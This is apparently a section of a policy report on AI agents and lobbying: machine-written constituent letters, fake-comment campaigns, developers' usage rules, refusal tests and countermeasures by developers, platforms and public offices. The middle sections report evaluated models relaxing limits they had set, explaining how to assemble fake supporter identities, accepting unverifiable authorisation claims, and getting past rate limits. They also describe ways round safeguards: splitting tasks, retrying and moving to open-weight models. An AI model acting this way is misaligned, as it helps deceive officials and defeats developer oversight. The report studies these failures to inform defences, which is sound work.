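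An agent could help a newcomer with part of that learning curve, such as finding the relevant rule, its history and the comment deadline. It would help much less if former officials are valuable mainly because their old colleagues return their calls.

Local bodies are another possibility. A planning committee may receive no professional lobbying on a minor item, so one well-argued submission could be the only detailed analysis its members read. Jenkins and colleagues did not find an advantage for donors in municipalities, which fits this picture, but only loosely. But councillors in a small town may know most of the people who write to them, so a polished report from a stranger could make them suspicious.

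The first experiment by Camp and colleagues weakens the argument that understaffed legislators depend on outsiders for information. The veteran lobbied a legislature with low pay, few staff and sessions of about four months. He should have done well there if the argument were right, but he had no detectable effect. The staff member may have done better because legislators trusted an insider. A biased AI assistant inside an understaffed office could benefit from the same trust, while an agent writing from outside would not.

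Contacts may matter more where there is little lobbying. *Policy Consequences of Revolving-Door Lobbying* examines earmarks, sums that Congress sets aside for particular projects, and finds that hiring former officials as lobbyists had the greatest additional effect where lobbying spending was low. A client that spends little but hires one well-connected former aide might therefore beat a rival whose AI agent wrote a better proposal.

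The remaining decisions are those where nobody has a contact or is spending money. None of these experiments measured whether an overworked clerk who receives an unsolicited briefing on such a decision is more likely to delete it or paste it into the committee's papers.

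## Can agents fake public pressure on officials?

Language models can write letters that legislators' offices answer almost as often as letters written by people. Campaigns have also used AI software to send officials comments in the names of people who say they never approved them. Nobody has proved that such messages changed a decision, but they may do as much harm by making officials distrust genuine mail.

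### Why officials count letters

Officials can't poll the public on every bill, so they use their mail as a rough substitute. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain that the effort of writing a letter shows that the writer cares about the issue. Several letters making the same point are a stronger sign. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* describes a former legislator whose briefing memos before votes included a tally of contacts from constituents.

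Staff say they give more weight to messages that took more effort. According to Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence*, 88% of congressional staff in one survey said personalised emails influence the member they work for. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether such campaigns work, reports a survey in which staff ranked individual messages above contact from lobbyists, and form letters below it. Staff have an obvious reason to say they rank voters above lobbyists, but less reason to say they favour one kind of letter over another. A language model removes the difference in effort, because it can write a thousand different letters almost as easily as a thousand copies of one.

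A calculation shows how this weakens the evidence. Suppose the committee's chair in the mining bill example thinks there is a 30% chance that many local voters care about the bill. If they do, there is an 80% chance that at least 20 of them will write. If they don't, the chance is 10%. Once 20 letters arrive, the chair should be 77% confident that many voters care:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77

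Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that someone has sent 20 convincing fake letters, whatever the voters think. At least 20 letters will then arrive 90% of the time if many voters care and 55% of the time if they don't, so the chair's confidence that many do should rise only to 41%. This is true even if every letter is real, so the anglers who wrote about their river lose influence merely because someone could have faked their letters.

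### Do real letters and calls change votes?

Two field experiments found that contact from constituents changes votes in state legislatures. In the first, which Daniel Bergan published in 2009, a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire directed its supporters' emails to a randomly chosen group from a sample of 120 legislators. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) reports that the emails had a significant effect on two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives* puts the increase in support at 20 percentage points, from an average of about three emails per legislator. If the emailed and control groups were the same size, that is about 12 extra supporters among 60 legislators.

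The second experiment tested phone calls about a bill requiring Michigan's public schools to adopt policies against bullying. A consulting firm called constituents, read them a short description of the bill and connected those who agreed to help to their legislator's office (Bergan 2015). The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2014) estimates that being targeted made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Among targeted legislators, those who received more calls were no more likely to support it.

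These effects are much larger than that of expert information from lobbyists, which Camp and colleagues found had no detectable effect on state legislators. One possible reason is that legislators can learn about a bill from many sources, while hearing from constituents also shows them that voters are watching. An observational study by Smith, a former Missouri state senator, also found that contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial effect on policy, while campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect.

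However, both experiments were small, and each covered only one bill. Bergan warns that bullying was a low-profile issue on which the parties had not taken clear positions, and expects smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues. A New Hampshire legislator also represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may be a lot. Members of the US Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013.

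If the results are right, a forger would need very few messages to influence an obscure state bill. A person could write three fake emails by hand, but an agent could do it for every legislator and every minor bill, with different wording each time. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 genuine messages in Michigan, at a cost of $440,000, and 2.2 million in Congress, at a cost of $58 million. Most of that cost is the value of volunteers' time, which a campaign of fake letters wouldn't need. The estimates are very uncertain (the Michigan range is 6,200 to 130,000 messages), and nobody knows whether they hold for very large campaigns.

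### How legislators answered machine-written letters

Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would treat machine-written letters as real. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators about guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was given examples of the students' letters and generated the rest.

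Blackwood (2023) reports in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* that lawmakers' offices replied to 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's. Reply rates were almost identical on guns and health care, but GPT-3's were lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by up to about four percentage points.

A reply shows that an office took a letter seriously enough to answer it, but not that the letter changed a vote. Some offices may also answer everything that isn't obviously spam. The gap in reply rates between machine-written and human-written letters was smaller than the gap other researchers had found between two senders' names. Magee reports that state legislators in that earlier experiment answered 60.5% of requests for help with voter registration from "Jake Mueller" and 55.3% of identical requests from "DeShawn Jackson". The two experiments used different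 requests in different years, but they suggest that the name on a letter can matter more than whether a machine wrote it.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Kreps and Kriner experiment with a newer model. Today's models would avoid many of GPT-3's mistakes, such as a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. Legislators also said they spotted fakes by the lack of local detail, but that clue is probably weaker now because an agent that can profile an official can also find details in local news. Some legislators, though, represent so few people that they recognised a fake from the name alone, and better writing wouldn't prevent that. Offices are also far more suspicious of AI than they were in 2020, so a new experiment might find a larger gap than the first one did.

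### Fake comments before language models

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. An investigation by New York's Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments submitted were fake (Arbel, 2021).

The broadband industry funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of the firms made up the responses, according to passages of the Attorney General's report quoted by Common Dreams (2021). Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* adds that these comments used real people's names and details without their consent. The campaign cost $4.2 million, or roughly 50 cents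 per fake comment. It also generated 500,000 fabricated letters to Congress, according to Free Press' *New York Attorney General Finds the Broadband Industry Funded Illegal Scheme* (2021), a press release from a group that supported the rules.

One college student in California used an automated script to submit about 7.7 million fake comments for the other side, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud (Today's General Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021). Three other companies paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

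The FCC repealed the rules, but its chairman already favoured doing so. The Attorney General's report describes many of the comments as "cover" for the repeal, which is more plausible than that they caused it. The comments were also easy to recognise as a mass campaign, because only 6% of all those submitted were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. A language model could have worded each comment differently, making the campaign harder to recognise.

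### The Southern California vote

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject two rules to reduce pollution from gas heating. The rules had taken nearly two years to develop and would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones, according to KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026).

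Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. Public records obtained by the Los Angeles Times show that the comments came through CiviClick, a company in Washington that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media reports that the consultant who hired CiviClick had ties to industry. The public still doesn't know who paid for the work.

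Whether this was astroturfing or ordinary outside lobbying depends largely on whether the named senders had consented. According to CleanTechnica (2026), which published a call by campaigners for a criminal investigation, agency staff contacted a sample of the senders, and at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it. Three denials show a serious problem, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many of the 20,000 comments were unauthorised.

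Planning Magazine reports that the comments swayed the board, while the Los Angeles Times says only that they may have. The cautious version is better supported, because board members could have opposed new fees on household appliances for many other reasons, and nobody has shown how they would have voted without the emails. Still, a spokesperson for the agency called the number of comments unusually high, and a single switched vote would have produced a tie, so even a small effect could have mattered.

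An AI software company sent the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator at least 85 comments opposing a phase-out of gas water heaters, according to a San Francisco Chronicle investigation described in Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026). Ten of the people named said they had not authorised the emails. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in Ohio and elsewhere have received seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy.

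In all of these cases, people or companies organised the campaign, and no agent is known to have planned one by itself. Inflating public opposition doesn't always require AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the US government's main website for draft regulations could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad tested this and raised one count from 310 to over a million (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). On another proposal, journalists reported 500,000 comments when there were about 164,000.

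US law gives federal agencies some protection from fake public pressure. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies have no duty to consider how many comments they receive, and that the law is more concerned with the substance of the arguments. A million copies of one comment therefore add little for an agency to consider, but ten thousand machine-written comments that each make a slightly different argument could take up far more staff time.

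### When officials stop trusting their mail

Officials can protect themselves from fake letters by giving all mass contact less weight, but then real constituents lose influence too. Mass contact began losing influence before language models. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) argues that a large number of messages used to be informative because it was expensive to produce, and that technology has removed most of that expense. The paper tested this with a survey of state legislators. According to a summary in National Affairs, the number of messages had no effect on how legislators responded on prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones.

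That seems to contradict Bergan's experiments, where contact increased support on fairly obscure bills. But the Michigan experiment also found no benefit from more calls. Legislators may take a few calls as a sign that voters care, but suspect a professional campaign when they get a flood of them. The survey also measured what legislators said they would do, which is weaker evidence than their votes.

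Newer evidence comes mainly from individual offices. Hollie Wickens, who handles constituents' cases for a Labour MP in Britain, said that about half of the office's emails now involve AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026) quotes her as saying that a small stream in 2024 had become an avalanche. Some researchers call this "agentic flooding". Most of these writers may well be real people with real problems. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) notes that writing to an MP used to take time, effort and some knowledge of how government works. People who lacked these can now get help from a chatbot, which is good for representation until the office can no longer keep up.

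Officials can also wrongly suspect real constituents. McCabe, an American legislator, lists signs of a machine-written letter, including vocabulary that doesn't match the named author's education or background. A constituent who left school early and used a chatbot to write a clear letter would fail that test, while a lawyer who did the same would probably pass.

The best measurement of lost trust in polished text comes from hiring. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* cites a study of 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website for contract work. Applicants who used an AI writing tool got more replies, but the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply fell by 51%, and employers relied more on applicants' work history. Officials who similarly relied less on letters would fall back on people they already know. Polls and public meetings,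 which Kreps and Kriner recommend, are better substitutes, though polls cost money and meetings favour people who have time to attend.

The reply-rate experiment tested real offices, so the evidence that fake letters deceive officials is in that respect stronger than the evidence that officials discount genuine ones. The evidence for discounting is mostly anecdotes, a comparison with employers and a survey from before language models. Nobody has measured whether genuine letters change fewer votes than they did in 2009. Repeating the Michigan experiment with real constituents would test this directly.

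Fake letters probably fool some officials and lead others to distrust all letters. A town council that receives five letters a year may believe 20 fakes, while a congressional office that receives thousands of messages a week is more likely to ignore them along with the real ones. The mine's owners could benefit from either reaction. If the chair believes their fake letters, the bill may never get a vote, and if the chair stops trusting letters altogether, the anglers' real ones won't help the bill get a vote.

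## What can AI developers do to prevent this?

AI developers can train models to refuse openly deceptive requests, and they can catch some influence operations early and ban the accounts behind them. They are much worse at spotting a dishonest campaign whose requests look like ordinary policy research, and they have no control over open-weight models.

AI developers set rules for how customers may use their models, and train the models to refuse some requests that break those rules. They then use classifiers to look for violations the models didn't refuse, and investigators decide which accounts to ban. Some developers also check who their customers are and share what they find with other companies and with governments.

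### What the rules forbid

OpenAI has the broadest ban. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". They also forbid classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization".

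OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Campaigns and advocates may use ChatGPT to summarise public records, write internal briefings or draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to decide which individual should get which message, or to tailor messages to individuals or groups, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out.

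Neither document defines lobbying. The definition of campaigning covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures, so it doesn't cover the bill in the mining example. On a plain reading, the ban on lobbying would stop the charity from using ChatGPT to write to the committee's chair, although the help article seems to allow the briefing that the letter is based on.

Anthropic once had a similar blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content, but dropped it in 2025 because the ban had hindered policy research and political writing. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, focuses on deception instead. Customers may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers", or send officials automated messages "at scale that conceal their artificial origin".

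According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the activity covered by the new section on deceptive campaigns was already prohibited by rules scattered across several sections. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the same revision ended a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

Anthropic's rules on profiling depend largely on purpose. Customers may not "compile dossiers or aggregate personal information on individuals" to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, which still allows a lobbyist's briefing. But another rule forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activities or associations. That rule exempts journalism but not lobbying, so read very literally, it could cover a charity whose agent checks a legislator's posts every morning.

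Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter and doesn't mention lobbying or campaigning. It forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" and deliberately misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Forbids "lobbying" | Allows it, but forbids hiding the sponsor or sending officials mass messages that hide their AI origin | No specific rule |
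| Political campaigning | Forbids messaging at scale | Allows it, but forbids deception | No specific rule |
| Profiling | Forbids it for "private or sensitive information" without authorisation | Forbids dossiers meant to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm | Forbids tracking people without consent |

OpenAI's ban on lobbying is easier to apply, because a letter to a legislator looks like lobbying whoever sends it, but it blocks the charity as well as the mine owners' consultancy. Anthropic's rule is fairer because it allows the charity's letter and forbids the consultancy's sham association, but Anthropic can enforce it only if it learns who is paying. An operator can also try to avoid one company's rules by switching to another company.

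OpenAI and Anthropic can relax their rules for governments. OpenAI approves some national security uses case by case, and Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate. Neither company mentions influence campaigns as a use it would approve. Still, governments were behind several of the known operations, so it matters which governments get exceptions and for what uses.

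### Campaigns that used ChatGPT anyway

In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that 39 candidates for the US Congress had declared payments for OpenAI subscriptions. About 30 political action committees and parties had also paid the company, with the Republican National Committee paying the most, roughly $9,700. OpenAI allows campaigns to use its products for internal work but not for advertising. Two of the candidates stated in their filings that they had used their subscriptions for advertising. Consultants told the newspaper that the filings understate how many campaigns use AI to write to voters. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the article at length.

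The Post also tested ChatGPT. In late July and early August, the chatbot wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a candidate, but in early September it refused the same request. It also wrote an email asking for donations to a particular candidate, then refused an identical request later the same day.

The newspaper had found the same gap three years earlier. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes that test, from August 2023, in which ChatGPT readily wrote a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump. Both investigations concerned voters, so they are only indirect evidence about letters to officials.

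In 2023, OpenAI objected to how FiscalNote described VoterVoice, a tool that helps interest groups send hundreds of millions of messages to elected officials, Semafor reported. It did not object to a related product that used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on improving their emails. OpenAI could see the problem because FiscalNote had advertised the product, which a covert operator would not do.

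### How often do models refuse?

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and help with legitimate ones, then measure how well it does both. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports a test with 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one.

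Longer conversations are harder for the models. In a second test, a simulated user worked through the tactics of an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 behaved appropriately in 94% of these conversations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled 299 of 300 harmful election prompts safely and refused none of the 300 harmless ones. In longer conversations about elections, it behaved appropriately 90% of the time, and the public version, Fable 5.1, did so 88% of the time on claude.ai.

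Mythos 5.1 did worse on a set of 112 malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. These covered surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. It refused 85.71% of them, or all but 16. Claude Opus 5, an older model, refused 93.75%. Anthropic gives one figure for all three kinds of task, so the refusal rate for surveillance alone could be higher or lower.

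A 90% success rate gives less protection than it seems, because an operator can try again. If each new conversation had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, there would be a 65% chance of at least one failure in ten conversations. However, repeated attempts leave evidence, and the September tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic adds in its products.

### What the refusal tests leave out

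The biggest omission is harmful requests that look like ordinary policy research. The April test would have classed a request for a briefing on a committee chair as legitimate and counted a refusal as a mistake. A model could therefore score 100% and still write the consultancy's briefing every time.

The September tests included a newer set of conversations that comes closer. Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. The scenarios include profiling dissidents and activists, and abuse that looks like routine work, such as classifying posts or editing text. Partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure. But the simulated users gradually reveal their deceptive purpose, which gives the model signs to detect that may be absent when an operator only asks for briefings.

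Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts. In one, Mythos 5.1 helped write messages for a social media campaign but refused to produce the posting schedule or the fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. That is roughly the line between advocacy and astroturfing. In other conversations, the model helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. When one user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with made-up identities, the model kept refusing but explained how to put one together.

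Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check. This matters for lobbying, where claims like "I work for the member's office" and "our client has approved this" are common and easy to invent.

None of these published scores is specific to requests about legislators, regulators or their staff. Anthropic also wrote and graded its own tests, and a Claude model played the users in the September conversations. Human operators with a budget and several months may find weaknesses that a simulated user doesn't.

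### Why most alarms are false

A classifier is a separate program that reads an exchange and estimates whether it breaks the rules. It can block the answer or flag the session for a person to review. The main difficulty is that abuse is rare.

Suppose one session in 10,000 is abusive, and a classifier catches 95% of abusive sessions while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In a million sessions, 100 are abusive and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest sessions. The chance that a flagged session is abusive is:

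95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

More than 99% of the alarms are therefore false. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, finding the 95 abusive sessions would take about 840 hours. If the developer blocked every flagged session automatically, it would block about 105 legitimate sessions for each abusive one.

The developer has to reduce false alarms, because even a perfect detection rate would catch only five more abusive sessions. For half of the flagged sessions to be abusive, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 honest sessions. That is very hard to achieve when an honest briefing and a dishonest one can contain the same words.

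### Patterns across an account

A developer can do much better by looking at everything an account does. In another invented example, one account in 10,000 belongs to an influence operation and every account has 20 sessions. A far weaker classifier flags only 30% of an operation's sessions, because most of them look ordinary, and 1% of everyone else's. The developer reviews any account with four or more flagged sessions.

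If the flags are independent, this rule finds 89% of the operations and wrongly picks out about one honest account in 23,500. Among a million accounts, reviewers would see about 89 operations and 43 honest users, so about two-thirds of these accounts would be abusive, compared with under 1% of flagged sessions in the first example.

The independence assumption makes the rule look more accurate than it would be in practice, because false alarms cluster on people whose normal work resembles abuse. If 1,000 of the million accounts belonged to lobbyists whose sessions triggered the classifier as often as an operation's do, the rule would pick out about 893 of them, and the share of reviewed accounts that were abusive would fall to about 9%.

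Reviewers therefore need to look for patterns that honest lobbyists seldom produce, rather than just counting flags. The consultancy in the mining example might ask for a briefing in one session, a website for an association of metalworkers in another, and comments from 30 supposed members in a third. A trade association could plausibly ask for the first two, but all three together suggest a front organisation, especially if nobody mentions a real member. The standing instructions in the UAE-linked operation and the batches of exactly 50 posts in Kenya were patterns of this kind.

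This method fails when the work is divided into small enough parts. In a test of Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, outside testers gave Fable 5.1 only harmless-looking parts of an attack. Six of ten sessions produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only with help from a second, weaker model. Political work would probably be easier to divide, because a speech or a briefing is useful on its own.

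### Investigations and bans

Once an account looks suspicious, people have to work out who is behind it. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team for this, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes several teams that look for covert influence operations. Investigators can compare an account's work with public websites, social media profiles and earlier cases, which a classifier reading one session can't do.

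Anthropic may warn customers, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Google combines automated systems with human review, and its help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, warns of restrictions after repeated violations. Google and OpenAI offer appeals, which matter because so many alarms are false.

A ban removes an operator's account and perhaps some stored work, but the operator keeps everything the model has already written. The UAE-linked operator had hundreds of sessions, and each one could have produced a finished document. Operators can also return under another name. Anthropic forbids this but can enforce the rule only if it recognises them.

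Bans may do more good by teaching investigators about misuse than by stopping the banned users. Anthropic says it used each case in its September report to strengthen its safeguards. However, nobody knows how many operations exist, so outsiders can't calculate what share developers catch.

### Checking who the customer is

A developer could also try to find out who the client is. OpenAI and Anthropic already verify customers for other risky uses of their models. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI gives verified people wider access to its models for cyber defence. Neither company describes an equivalent for lobbying or political research.

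A developer could ask registered lobbyists to link their accounts to their entries in a public register and name the client for each project. In return, the lobbyists could use features that the developer restricts for everyone else, such as sending messages to many offices. Misleading the developer about the client would then be a clear reason for a ban, even if every message was accurate.

Such a check would stop fewer professionals than amateurs. The UAE's operator copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation, and a consultancy can register a company. Knowing who a customer is also doesn't establish who is using the account. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

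Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register applications built on its models. It then replaced this requirement with automated and manual monitoring. It has now brought back prior approval, but only for services that resell direct access to its models. This closes a gap, because a reseller can hide many unrelated customers behind a single account.

### Sharing what investigators find

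AI developers can share indicators, which are traces that help others recognise an operation, such as web addresses, account names or distinctive phrases. This is useful because a developer may see only the drafts, a social media platform only the published posts, and an email provider only the messages to officials.

Sharing intelligence has already worked in at least one case, when a lead from OpenAI helped Anthropic find the Kenyan operation. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. Officials who have been profiled would presumably want to know, but neither company promises in its rules to tell them.

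Indicators also go out of date. The Russian espionage group in the same report used agents that checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Changing the name and website of a fake institute is easier than rebuilding malware, so a list of known fronts might be out of date within a few weeks.

Marking AI-generated content helps with a narrower problem. OpenAI is adding SynthID, an invisible watermark, to images made with its tools, alongside metadata that records their origin. These marks could expose a forged photograph of a legislator, but they wouldn't help an adviser who receives a misleading letter, because they are for images.

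### What monitoring costs honest advocates

Lawful lobbying depends on some confidentiality. A charity's drafts may reveal which committee members it considers weak, what compromise it would accept and which official has been talking to it. A classifier that screens for misuse has to scan those drafts, and if it raises a false alarm, someone outside the charity may read them. Reviewing a whole account is more accurate but more intrusive, because the reviewer sees the entire strategy.

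The problem is more serious when the campaign is about AI. OpenAI publicly supports two bills in the US Congress on AI and elections. If a group used ChatGPT to plan a campaign against these bills, it would be revealing its plans to a company that wants the bills to pass, and it would have reason to distrust that company even without any sign of misuse.

Wrongful restrictions also hurt small groups most. A two-person charity that loses access for a week might miss the only hearing on its bill, while a large company has staff, lawyers and probably a second supplier. OpenAI's ban on tailored messages also puts small groups at a disadvantage, since big organisations can pay people to write them.

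Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist quoted in the Washington Post, complained that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop a policy on early education but not to write a post promoting it. Wilson sells advice to campaigns and has an interest in looser rules. His complaint is still reasonable, because the rule depends on the type of document, not on whether anyone is being deceived. OpenAI argues that its limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

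Developers sometimes accept many false alarms. Anthropic, for example, knowingly blocks some harmless cybersecurity work because the worst outcomes are so serious. The same caution would be hard to justify for lobbying, where the blocked user may be a citizen trying to influence their own government.

### What if operators use open-weight models?

The main objection to these measures is that an operator can avoid the developer's rules, classifiers and investigators by downloading an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one was about six months behind.

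Raschka's estimate comes from general benchmark scores, so the gap for influence campaigns could be different. If the gap is similar, an open-weight model would match Mythos 5.1's near-perfect scores on Anthropic's simulated campaign around the end of 2026. The gap may not matter for simpler work, such as writing a competent briefing, which doesn't require the newest model. Open-weight models were already among the best at identifying anonymous people in Wen and Li's tests.

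Political operators have considered this route for years. In January 2024, OpenAI cut off the developer of a chatbot that imitated presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The group paying for the bot reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. Campaigns & Elections' *Big Firms Are Experimenting With AI For Content* describes a Republican firm that experimented with Meta's open Llama 2 but still followed the AI companies' rules.

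People who defend developers' controls reply that closed models are more convenient. Operators don't need their own hardware or technical staff to use them, the models come with working tools, and the newest ones make fewer mistakes. Many operators evidently agree. For example, the user who asked for help with the campaign against Takaichi knew about open-weight models but returned to ChatGPT even after a refusal.

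This reply is right about some operators, but the published cases can't show how many others have already switched. Convenience probably matters most to small consultancies and lone operators, who lack technical staff and may not think they are doing anything wrong. It matters much less to an intelligence service that can run its own computers. Developers' controls delay such a service somewhat and catch the occasional careless employee.

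Early detection is the stronger part of a developer's response because it helps even when the operator has other tools. One careless session can reveal a front organisation's name or a list of targets, which investigators can use to warn others about work the operator does elsewhere. A quick refusal or ban denies the operator help, but it may also end the developer's only view of the campaign. Watching for another week could reveal the sponsor, but the developer would have to let the model keep helping.

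## What can platforms, public institutions and the law do?

Platforms can remove fake accounts, public offices can check who is writing to them, and laws can require paid campaigners to name their sponsors. Against a small covert campaign, checks by the targeted office look most promising, because the campaign may never use a social network and its sponsor is unlikely to register. Few of these measures have published results, and nobody appears to have tested one against an AI agent that lobbies officials.

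| Measure | Step it interrupts | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing coordinated accounts | Delivery | Yes. The campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts within days |
| Labelling AI agents | Delivery | An EU duty has applied since August 2026, with no measured effect yet |
| Contacting a sample of senders | Delivery | Yes. Southern California's air regulator found at least three people who denied writing |
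| Checking witnesses and institutes | Choice of messenger | The US House requires witnesses to disclose some foreign payments |
| Removing personal data | Profiling and mapping | US federal judges have had this right since 2022, but its effect on AI profiling is unknown |
| Personal phishing warnings | Delivery | On two academics, with no detection rate |
| Testing models before release | Potentially all five | Developers test for manipulation, mostly of the public |
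| Lobbying and foreign-agent registers | Planning and delivery | Yes, but mainly with sponsors willing to register |

Of these measures, only tests of the models themselves interrupt the first step, in which an agent chooses a decision to influence and finds out who controls it. Honest lobbying requires public agendas and committee lists, so an agent can always read them.

### Platforms and email services

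Social networks look for groups of accounts that one operator controls. Signs include shared devices, matching wording and posts within seconds of each other. Agents can easily vary the wording, but the experiment with 50 simulated accounts suggests that timing may still reveal them.

Honest campaigns can show the same signs. If the charity in the mining bill example asks 300 supporters to post its message at noon, their accounts will look much like a network of fake ones. Platforms therefore have to find out who controls the accounts before removing them.

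Platforms also limit how often an account can post, and may ask new users for a phone number. Claude Mythos 5.1 handled both in Anthropic's simulated campaigns. These measures may be harder to get past on real platforms, but they probably do more to make a large campaign expensive than to stop a capable agent.

With labels, people would know when they are dealing with an agent. California already forbids the deceptive use of undisclosed bots, but only when the aim is to sell something or influence a vote in an election, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159* (2026). That law would not cover a bot that lobbied a committee chair about a bill.

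The EU's rule is broader. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Amendments in July gave companies until 2 December to mark synthetic content from older systems but did not delay this duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The rule probably covers an agent that emails an adviser and answers the replies, but probably not a letter that an agent drafts and a person sends.

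A label doesn't identify the sponsor, and it may put honest users at a disadvantage. If officials give labelled messages less weight and only the charity obeys the rule, the charity will lose influence to the mine owners' consultancy.

Email services can verify which domain a message came from. Since 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to set up this verification. It makes forging an email from a real charity harder, but the consultancy's sham association would pass because it owns its domain. A dozen emails a month is also far below any bulk limit.

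### Are the constituents real?

The simplest way to find forged letters is to ask a sample of the people named. Suppose that 5% of 20,000 comments are forged. The chance that a random sample of *n* senders includes at least one forgery is about:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 60 senders, the chance is 95%. Staff could contact 60 people in a day, and they would need to contact about as many even if 200,000 comments had arrived.

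This assumes that everyone answers. If only a third do, staff would have to contact about 180 people, and a forger may have invented some of the addresses. Finding one forgery also doesn't show which of the other comments are genuine. The office would have to ask everyone to confirm their comments, or discount the whole campaign, including the comments from real people.

A legislature could instead accept a digital token issued by a trusted body, such as an election authority, that has checked the sender's address. The office would learn only that the sender lives in the district and has not already written about the bill. If the trusted body couldn't see how people used their tokens, nobody would have a list of who wrote about what. No legislature appears to have published a trial of this for constituents' mail.

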